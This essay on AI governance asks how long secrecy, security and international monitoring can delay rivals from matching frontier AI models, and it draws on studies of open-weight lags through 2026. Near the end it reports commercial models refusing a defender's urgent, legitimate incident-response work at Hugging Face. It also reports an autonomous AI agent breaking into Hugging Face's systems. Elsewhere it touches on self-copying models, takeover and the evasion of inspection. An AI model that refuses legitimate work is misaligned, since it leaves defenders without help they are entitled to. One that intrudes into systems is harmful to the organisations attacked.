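People disagree most about the fourth premise. Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, doubted that large AI organisations could keep software secret from motivated, well-resourced actors. She also expected them to stay fairly open, because secrecy makes it harder to recruit good researchers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), is equally critical of AI companies' security but more hopeful about what they could achieve. He thinks that only dozens of people need to know the key details of a given breakthrough, so a company could vet and monitor them. He cites quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation.

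Trading firms show that short, valuable secrets can survive for a while, but these firms don't face a foreign intelligence service that treats their secrets as its first priority. Aschenbrenner reports a security expert's view that China could probably still steal AGI weights from a private company even after a crash security programme. The expert thought that only something like a government project could reduce the probability of theft to single-digit percentages. Even a risk of a few per cent a year accumulates, but at 5 per cent a year the mean wait for a theft is about twenty years. If Aschenbrenner is right about what governments can do, theft therefore matters less than rediscovery.

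### How much hardware a rediscovery takes

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked at how much computing power researchers had needed to make past discoveries. He listed 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models from 2024. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive phase of training. For each innovation, he added up the computation used for every model in the original paper and noted the researchers' hardware.

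About half of the innovations would still have been possible under a limit of eight H100s, a common NVIDIA AI processor. The Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, was developed on a single machine with eight older processors that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. An outsider can rent eight processors faster than the H100 for about $21 an hour. Scher (2026) cites Barnett's result in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* and adds that he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

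The result shows that rediscovery takes a manageable amount of resources, but not how quickly it happens. Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported, so he missed failed attempts and most later tests of whether ideas worked in larger models. He also left out closed companies' unpublished discoveries. The researchers he studied built on each other's publications. If every laboratory had kept its results secret, each would have had to rediscover the earlier steps as well.

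The hardware needed is also growing. Among innovations that took significant computation, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold each year, and the speed of the hardware about doubled. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take around 1,000 H100s. That is still only 1% to 10% of the hardware developers used to train frontier models in 2025, but it is more than most hobbyists and small university groups have access to.

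A more serious objection is that some ideas are useful only at large scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) investigated an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much extra computation each model needed to perform as well as before. The improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold efficiency gain in total.

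They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 gave a factor of 352. The second scale-dependent change was a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data. Together, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation.

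If this is right, an outsider with eight processors could invent an important method, see a modest benefit and drop it. Scher therefore expects researchers who want to push the frontier to need more computing power, which makes them easier to detect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up. Researchers with only small machines might then look for methods that suit small machines, and the lack of hardware would hold them back less than Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest.

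Scale-dependence also affects what a project should hide. The most valuable secret may be that a known idea works at large scale, because knowing this saves a rival an expensive experiment. It is also one of the hardest secrets to keep, since it fits in one sentence and a successful product may reveal it.

### The atomic bomb

The usual historical comparison is the atomic bomb, where secrecy both succeeded and failed. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission so that Nazi Germany could not use their results. Niels Bohr replied that secrecy must never enter physics. Enrico Fermi also thought the idea absurd, but in late 1940 he reluctantly withheld his measurements of graphite.

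These measurements showed that graphite would make a good moderator, the material that slows neutrons so a chain reaction can continue. In early 1941 Walther Bothe, working in Heidelberg, measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. German physicists turned to heavy water instead and never had enough of it for their key experiments. Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed the German bomb. The nuclear historian Arvin Quist, quoted in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), says only that the German programme might have been significantly different if its scientists had known the American results.

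Quist's wording is safer, because Fermi's silence removed a chance to correct the German error but did not cause it. A German team that measured graphite properly would have lost nothing from his silence. Secrecy can therefore slow rediscovery by depriving rivals of a check on their own work, but how much depends on the mistakes they happen to make. The basic science was already public. Szilard also needed only a limited delay, since Germany surrendered in May 1945.

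Secrecy failed to keep the atomic bomb from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, and other spies passed on information about the bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, four years after the first American test. It is hard to say how much of that delay secrecy caused, because that depends on how quickly Soviet scientists would have succeeded with everything the Americans knew, and they already had an important part of it. The Soviet bomb also came from both espionage and the Soviet Union's own work. Stolen information helped Soviet scientists choose what to build, but they still had to produce the plutonium and make the design work.

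Nuclear weapons have spread much less than nuclear knowledge. Mark and Scher count nine nuclear-armed states and no widely publicised report of a non-state group with a bomb. They cautiously attribute some of this to classification, but note that a bomb requires infrastructure as well as discoveries. An outsider who learns an AI training method, like a state that learns how a bomb works, still needs a large industrial effort to use it. Stolen weights are different because they are the product of that effort. Aschenbrenner compares their theft to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb built at Los Alamos.

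### Secrecy by law

A government can try to stop anyone under its jurisdiction from publishing dangerous research. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. Mark and Scher consider whether Congress could treat dangerous AI research the same way. Selected agencies could classify certain kinds of research, and anyone who published it would face penalties like those for disclosing other classified information.

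The main obstacle to blocking publication in the US is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. US courts presume that an order to stop someone from publishing, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop The New York Times from publishing a classified Department of Defense study. To get such an order, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher doubt that speculative risks from AI would meet this test without hard evidence.

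In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. His court is the only one to have considered the born-secret rule directly. The government dropped the case after a newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter that contained the sources for the bomb's development. The order had delayed the article for a few months but did not keep the information from being published elsewhere. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the born-secret rule.

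Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. If they are right, algorithms are harder to restrict by law than weights. They are also harder to guard in other ways, because someone can pass on an idea in conversation, whereas weights fill a terabyte. Prosecuting someone after a leak may reveal more secrets in a public trial. American classification also doesn't stop a researcher in another country from finding the same idea.

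### When a delay is enough

Even if all four premises hold, a delay is enough for a project that can use its AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Suppose the project needs *τ* years before it can act. The chance that no outsider acquires a dangerous AI in that time is e^(−*λτ*), where *λ* is the total rate per year at which outsiders acquire one.

At the rates in the invented example, a project that needs three months has a 78 per cent chance of success with ordinary security and an 88 per cent chance if every route except rediscovery is closed. If it needs two years, the length of takeoff that Yudkowsky and his readers discussed, the chances are 14 and 37 per cent. Tight security therefore makes the most difference when takeoff is neither very fast nor very slow. In a very fast takeoff the project would probably succeed without tight security, and in a takeoff that lasts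 decades it would almost certainly lose its lead even with it.

Aschenbrenner makes a milder version of this argument. He thinks a lead of one or two years, but not one or two months, would give the first project a reasonable margin for making AI safe, even if it did not stop its rivals completely.

According to Bergal, the plan could fail because the first safe AGI might not be able to protect the world against unsafe ones that others build soon afterwards. The project would then have used up its head start and prevented nothing. This is especially likely if defence is harder than attack, or if many people can build unsafe AGI at about the same time. The plan also gives one project the power to decide who may build AI, which was Hibbard's original fear. A separate question is how much a shorter delay can help defenders, who may acquire substitutes more slowly than sophisticated attackers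 do.

### Hardware as a second barrier

The four premises are about information, but an outsider also needs computing power. If the outsider can gather both at the same time, the wait depends on whichever takes longer. A rival who needed three years to build a large data centre would wait three years whether it stole the training code after one year or two.

Extra computing power also helps the leader as methods improve. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that if both sides benefit equally from the same trick, a tenfold gap in computing power remains tenfold. This limits what an outsider gains from a leaked method. The outsider can reach the leader's current capability, but the leader has the same method and more hardware, so it can move further ahead. Hardware is also easier to watch than ideas. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that a few factories produce nearly all high-end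 AI chips, and that relatively few large data centres hold most AI computing power.

The barrier does little against someone who steals finished weights, which need only a few processors to run. It also gets lower over time, though estimates of the speed differ. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, is the source of the 60-fold yearly fall that Barnett cites. A commenter on the post objects that the figure depends on models such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods and so make the next efficient model look like a bigger advance. The commenter accepts, however, that later developers can match such models with much less computation, which is what matters to someone trying to catch up.

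Abiri argues against relying on hardware alone, because Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones even though the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model in January 2025 using H800 chips, which US export rules restricted. The model's reported training cost was about $6 million, though Abiri notes that the full cost of development was probably much higher. Export controls may have slowed such companies, but they did not give American developers a lasting lead.

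### Whether a halt could bring the rates close to zero

The fourth premise is about what a project can do, but governments have more options. A binding international halt could restrict rediscovery. Scher and Barnett have studied such a halt at MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, and both think governments may need one.

Scher guesses that if an agreement made frontier AI research a crime, total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If rediscovery fell in proportion, the invented rate of 0.5 rediscoveries a year would drop to between 0.005 and 0.05, and the mean wait would rise from two years to between 20 and 200. Outsiders might still make the discovery eventually, but a delay that long would be close to prevention for most practical purposes.

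The estimate depends on whether governments can catch violators. Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms that might help:

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants, sting operations |
| Known high-risk organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, AI review of code, checks before publication |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of what models are used for |
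| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Security for algorithms, data and models that can do AI research |

He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding secret projects. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. Inspectors could also demand access at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand such inspections of one another, and the inspected member cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this right.

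Reviewing the code of large training runs would work even if inspectors missed the original research. A hidden group might discover a better method on a small cluster, but because important ideas depend on scale, it would want a large cluster to make full use of the method. If inspectors monitor all the large clusters, they can look there for undeclared methods.

Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem. Research needs far fewer chips than training does, and chips are almost the only physical trace it leaves. At present a secret programme would also have to recruit from a small number of capable researchers, probably tens of thousands worldwide, and other people might notice their absence. But once AI systems can do the research, a government with hidden chips and a suitable model will no longer need to recruit anyone.

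Scher's catalogue also includes secrecy. If companies stopped publishing and secured their methods, this would "initially delay" forbidden projects but give no continuing assurance that those projects had not advanced. Scher therefore accepts that secrecy alone can delay spread but not prevent it, and relies on inspection and enforcement to keep rediscovery slow.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks how long governments will keep this option. He proposes limiting the computing power used for any one training run, monitoring data centres, and restricting research that would make the limit ineffective. Existing models could stay in use unless they were catastrophically dangerous. He lists fifteen developments that could defeat such a plan and rates five almost impossible to reverse. Two are advances in knowledge: continued algorithmic progress and new approaches to building AI. The other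 three are the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of models that can survive and copy themselves without human help.

A dangerous model would be a problem even if its developer never released it, because nobody knows how to prove that all copies of its weights are gone. Tamper-proof training logs would not prove this, since someone might extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, which the developer could do more easily than an outsider. Inspectors might also arrive after someone had made a copy. Rival governments would then have to monitor even small clusters for signs that the model was running, and could not be sure of finding every cluster.

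Given the first premise, even a worldwide halt could not take back a model that already exists, though it could make it much less likely that anyone builds a new one. Barnett sees no clear sign that would warn governments before they lose that option, and recommends that they start tracking chips and preparing inspections now.

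## How long the delay has lasted in practice

No government has tried the kind of halt that Scher and Barnett study. The only measurable delays come from developers who kept a model private while everyone else was free to catch up.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and LLaMA

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full one in November. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young researchers from Brown University, published a model of the same size that they had trained themselves. OpenAI had described GPT-2's design in a paper but kept the training text private, so they collected similar text from the web. Outsiders therefore had a similar model about six months after the announcement,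 and three months before OpenAI released its own.

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2. OpenAI never released its weights, and customers could only send it text and read the replies. Two years later, Meta released OPT, a set of models whose largest version was the same size as GPT-3, though researchers had to apply for access to that version. In *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), Ben Cottier concluded that the main obstacle for developers trying to build similar models was access to computing power, followed by engineering skill. They already knew roughly what to build from OpenAI's paper.

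In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA's weights to researchers whose applications it approved, and about a week later somebody leaked them on an Internet forum. The cost of training had protected GPT-3 from being copied for two years, but it didn't protect LLaMA, because anyone who had the weights could use the model without training it themselves.

### Lags in 2026

Current studies mostly compare closed models with open-weight ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one capability index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. That date was, on average, four months earlier.

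The "not significantly better" criterion shortens the measured lag considerably. Epoch re-estimates its index many times from resampled benchmark scores and counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the re-estimates. If the open model must score higher outright, the average lag grows to six months.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that keeps one scale for old and new models. He took the day on which an open model's weights became public and counted back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score. Several flagship releases were two to six months behind:

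| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 64 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 95 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

An open model's lag is shortest on the day it launches, then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had matched Claude Fable 5.1, was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither model had changed. The average over those four weeks was about 79 days. Epoch averages the lag over every day, while Raschka's launch figures are for launch day only, so Epoch's method should give longer lags even where both use the same scores.

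In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 4 to 7 months behind closed models in the ability to break into computer systems. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The shorter figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The longer figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. One simulates a company with about twenty computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven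 months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall because it cannot keep up a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

Other measurements of cyber ability give similar delays. Lyptus Research put open models about 5.7 months behind in a study of 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October 2026, Epoch AI placed a newer model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind, according to its collection *Open-weight models*. The improvement that AISI saw in July may therefore have stopped, although AISI and Epoch use different tests.

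AISI also warned that its result did not predict how quickly open models would match the unusually large jumps made in April 2026 by two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on cyber benchmarks.

Kimi K3 provided an early test of this in July. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined it using ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32 per cent for Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious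 kind of break-in, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

Three months later its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was much closer. It scored 74.7 per cent on ExploitBench, according to a table in ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that apparently came from Moonshot AI. That is nearly the average of the American leaders in July, though by then the best closed models scored between 83 and 100 per cent. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately weakened the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. Part of the remaining gap was therefore Moonshot's choice, and another developer might choose differently.

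### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that followers are getting faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning models, and agents that carry out long tasks. They tested each era's main models on benchmarks that people took seriously at the time. In each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model of the new kind.

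The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 appeared, and has grown since. Epoch AI's averages are also slight evidence of a growing gap, since its earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was only three months.

These findings are compatible. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long followers take to match the *first* closed model of an era, and by then the leaders may have released several better ones. Followers can match each new capability sooner than the last and still fall further behind the current leader if the leaders are also speeding up. For a project that wants to keep one particular capability to itself, the time followers take to match it is the more relevant measure, and also the less encouraging one.

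The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap for Chinese models, now three to six months, might widen to nine. The United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, has allegedly postponed releases as a result.

### Why the figures differ

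DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026, and its measured lag varies from two months to eight depending on the test.

| Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose and reported | About level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | About level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated company network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
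| CAISI's tests in five fields | About level with GPT-5 | About 8 months |

The two-month and eight-month figures both appear in the evaluation by CAISI (2026). The agency tested the model on nine benchmarks in cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It had committed itself to the set of tests in advance, so it could not pick those that made DeepSeek look weak. It then fitted a model from educational testing, in which each AI system *i* has an ability *θᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the chance of success is

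*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))).

CAISI measures a model's ability and a task's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model has an even chance of success, and each additional 200 points of ability triples its odds. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the leading American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

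The difference is small on some public tests and large on tests that developers cannot see. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, and GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent. On PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

*How far behind are open models* finds this pattern across 17 benchmarks. It sets a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. Open models are 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. The likely explanation is that developers of open models train on the public questions, or very similar ones, intentionally or not.

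Some errors make the gap on private benchmarks look too large. Testers often run open models through other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and faulty software there can lower a model's scores. OpenAI has also had access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and this may have helped closed models cross thresholds early. Even so, the public and private results differ enough that a lag estimated from public tests alone is probably too short.

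Individual rankings are even less stable. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at designing web pages. In the same month, it failed to take over a single target in ExploitBench. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Artificial Analysis gave that model 55 points when it appeared in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. Within weeks, Artificial Analysis changed its tests and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware then reported scores of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for the new leader. On Agent Arena, which rates models by how well they perform tasks for real users, Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall.

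Some reports give the gap as a difference in scores, which is hard to convert into months. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that Chinese models were only 3 per cent behind on a general benchmark in October, scoring 81.1 against 83.4. Near the top of a test, a few points may represent many months of progress or almost none. In the same month, Epoch found a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks.

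The measured delay also depends on the direction of the comparison. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that it took more than a year for an open model, Llama 3.1 405B, to replicate what GPT-4 could do. Raschka puts the same Llama model only 71 days behind. Both can be right, because by the time Llama 3.1 405B appeared, it had passed GPT-4 and matched a much newer closed model. Raschka looks back from the open model and measures the age of the closed model it equals. Someone who has just built a powerful closed model wants to know how long it will remain unmatched, which becomes known only when another model matches it. The backward-looking figures also omit any capability that no open model has yet reached.

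Measuring the delay by the age of the closed model that was matched also doesn't show how far ahead the best model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best closed model at the time scored 60.

### What the lags leave out

All these clocks start when a company offers a model to the public. Raschka points out that the company may have reached the same score earlier with a private model, and Epoch adds that leading developers do not always release their best ones. Suppose the leader waits *h*₁ before release and the follower waits *h*₂. Then

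lag between internal successes = published lag + *h*₁ − *h*₂.

If a leader tested its model for three months before release and a follower for one, a published lag of two months would mean a real lag of four. Part of the follower's wait is sometimes public. For example, Moonshot AI began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 but published the weights only on 4 November. A second company could sell access to a model of this level 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1 came out, and everyone else could download one after 64 days. When a leader offers a model only to selected customers, its wait before release (*h*₁) may be much longer.

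The followers here are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Meta and Amazon, all companies with large budgets and closed teams. Their lags do not show how long a group of volunteers or a terrorist organisation would need to build a comparable model, and most such groups may never manage it. But once a company publishes a model's weights, these groups can run it on rented processors. People with only a home computer have to wait longer. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models of up to a year earlier.

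Developers can catch up without a leak. Moonshot AI reached the level of Claude Fable 5.1, and no one has shown that it had that model's weights or code.

The lag is an upper limit on the delay that secrecy caused. If a follower was really four months behind, secrecy delayed it by at most four months, and by less if it would have needed some of that time for training even with the leader's papers. Publishing the weights would have let the follower catch up almost at once, but publishing only the methods might have left most of the lag in place.

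### Falling costs

Lags would be much longer if every follower had to spend as much as the leader. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects of a capability becoming cheaper to train. More people can afford it (the access effect), and those who could already afford it use the savings to build something better (the performance effect). Followers can therefore reach last year's level quickly without ever catching up with the leader, which roughly matches the 2026 measurements.

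Two models in Epoch's data illustrate the access effect. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and Epoch estimates that its training took 3.3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Three months later DeepSeek published a new version of R1 with an almost identical score on Epoch's index, 142.2 against 142.0. Its training took an estimated 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eighth as many. The computation needed for a given score did not generally fall eightfold in those three months. DeepSeek may already have used more efficient methods than Anthropic, and it may have learned from other companies' models.

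Estimates of the general trend vary too widely to show how much of the catching up it explains. Barnett estimated that the computing power needed for a given capability fell by between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power and no help beyond this trend would need 25 months to reach the leader's present capability at the 3-fold rate, and a little under seven months at the 60-fold rate.

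The lags measured in 2026 are mostly between two and ten months. If followers were helped only by cheaper training, these lags would fit only the faster estimates of progress. If progress is closer to the slow end, either followers get help from somewhere else, or the leaders put only part of their extra computing power into any one model. The second is quite plausible, because a company with many customers also needs processors to serve them and to run experiments.

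### Distillation

Training on a rival's answers is the most disputed form of such help. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three companies of doing this. Of the 16 million exchanges, it attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

The number of exchanges does not measure how much a model gained from them, because a few well-chosen answers to hard problems may help it more than millions of routine ones. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, and the US security agencies that back Anthropic are not neutral in this dispute.

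Cloutier and colleagues describe distillation as part of a longer cycle. A leading company completes some promising research, trains an impressive model and sells it widely. Other developers then work out what the key advances were, reproduce them and catch up. Distillation speeds this up, but competitors can also catch up without it, because they can learn from a product on sale which kind of research succeeds.

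Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on general ability but far behind on exploits, and The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation may be the reason. The public versions of the leading American models have safeguards against harmful cyber requests, which AISI and CAISI had switched off for their comparison. A company that trained on answers from the public versions would get many good examples of ordinary programming but few working exploits. Kimi K3 might also be weak at hacking because Moonshot AI trained it for other things. Kimi K3.1 Pro's rapid improvement shows that the company could make up much of the difference within months, by whatever means.

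The leaders' countermeasures may provide better evidence. If distillation is important, lags should grow as companies make it harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and several developers now hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful to copy. Tom's Hardware relays a report that DeepSeek is struggling with this, and its estimate of a nine-month gap assumes that the defences work. However, the United States tightened access to chips at about the same time, so a wider gap in 2027 could be due to either the defences or the chip restrictions.

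### Leaked and stolen code

People have also taken or exposed AI developers' code and documents, but with much less visible effect than the LLaMA leak. The documents the former Google employee took could have saved a competitor some experiments and design work, but not the cost of chips and data centres.

In July 2026, three Hacktron AI researchers reached OpenAI's main repository. Nobody has reported that a rival obtained code through them, but if three people could get past OpenAI's defences, a hostile intelligence service presumably could too.

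Press reports in 2026 also said that Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, in a public software package. Claude Code runs on the customer's computer, where it gives the model instructions and lets it read files and run commands. The model itself stays on Anthropic's servers. Competitors could study how Anthropic directs its model through long programming tasks, and this know-how is probably useful to anyone building a similar tool. They did not get Claude's weights, its training data or the program that trained it. Anyone who copied the package would still need a model, and could either pay for a closed one or download an open one that was a few months behind.

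## Who is delayed, and what the time can be used for

A delay of a few months is worth having only if it holds back people who would do harm and somebody uses the time. The project can use it for safety research on its leading system, which nobody else can study yet. Software makers, hospitals and power companies can repair weaknesses in society's defences. Governments can make political decisions, such as setting a deadline for those repairs. A project that keeps everything secret can still use its lead for its own safety research, but defenders and governments can do little about a danger they have not heard of.

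### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time lag between the leading models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. She offers the idea as an alternative to strict nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals indefinitely.

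Toner thinks such a policy would fail because a terrorist does not need the best model available. Attacking a power grid takes only a model that is good enough for the job, and such a model keeps getting cheaper to build. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear bomb kept shrinking until the traces in the soil of a large plot of land were enough. Inspectors would have to watch more and more people, and would still become less effective.

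A buffer runs from the date somebody clearly forecasts a capability to the date it is widely available, so it may start before any model has the capability. Suppose testers see a capability coming six months before the first model has it, and an open-weight model follows six months after that. Defenders then have a year. Secrecy can lengthen only the second six months, but better forecasting lengthens the first. Toner therefore welcomes uplift trials, in which companies measure how much their models help people with a dangerous task such as making a biological weapon.

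According to CyberScoop, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, forecast in June 2026 that the hacking abilities of restricted models would become broadly available within the year, despite the companies' efforts to limit access.

Toner suggests preparing for AI-assisted hacking by training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models' abilities into common defensive software, and planning for recovery from large attacks. She suggests preparing for engineered diseases by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and working on a universal flu vaccine. She is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as sketches. The measures also take very different amounts of time. A software company can often write a patch within days, but a universal vaccine may take many years, so a buffer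 as short as the lags measured in 2026 would help much more with patching than with developing the vaccine.

Toner admits that a buffer may be too short, or may end abruptly if someone finds a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also applies the idea only to misuse by people. In an AI takeover, the danger would come from the leading system itself, so it would not help that everyone else's models were weaker.

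### Attackers and defenders catch up at different speeds

Outsiders reach a capability at different times. Commey models this with separate acquisition rates for two groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, obtain an adequate substitute for the restricted model at a rate λS. Defenders, the many organisations and volunteers who protect their own systems, obtain one at a rate λD. The adversaries may well be faster, because they can steal weights or buy access through intermediaries, which a defender such as a small hospital can't do.

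Anyone who obtains a substitute after *T* years keeps it from then on. If later years count for less, at a discount rate *ρ*, this access is worth e^(−*ρT*)/*ρ*. The average over all possible waiting times is

*A* = *λ* / (*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)).

The result rises with *λ*, so restriction gives adversaries a net access advantage exactly when λS is greater than λD. In Commey's baseline example, λS is 0.95 a year, λD is 0.70 and *ρ* is 0.35. Adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. Under the formula, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90. An immediate release would give both groups 2.86, the maximum.

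Commey's best real example of a delayed defender is Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of its systems. The company's response team tried to analyse the attack with leading models on commercial services, but they refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The team then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. One incident isn't enough to estimate how often such refusals happen, but it shows that restrictions on a model can delay people with a legitimate and urgent use for it.

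### Why faster attackers do not settle the matter

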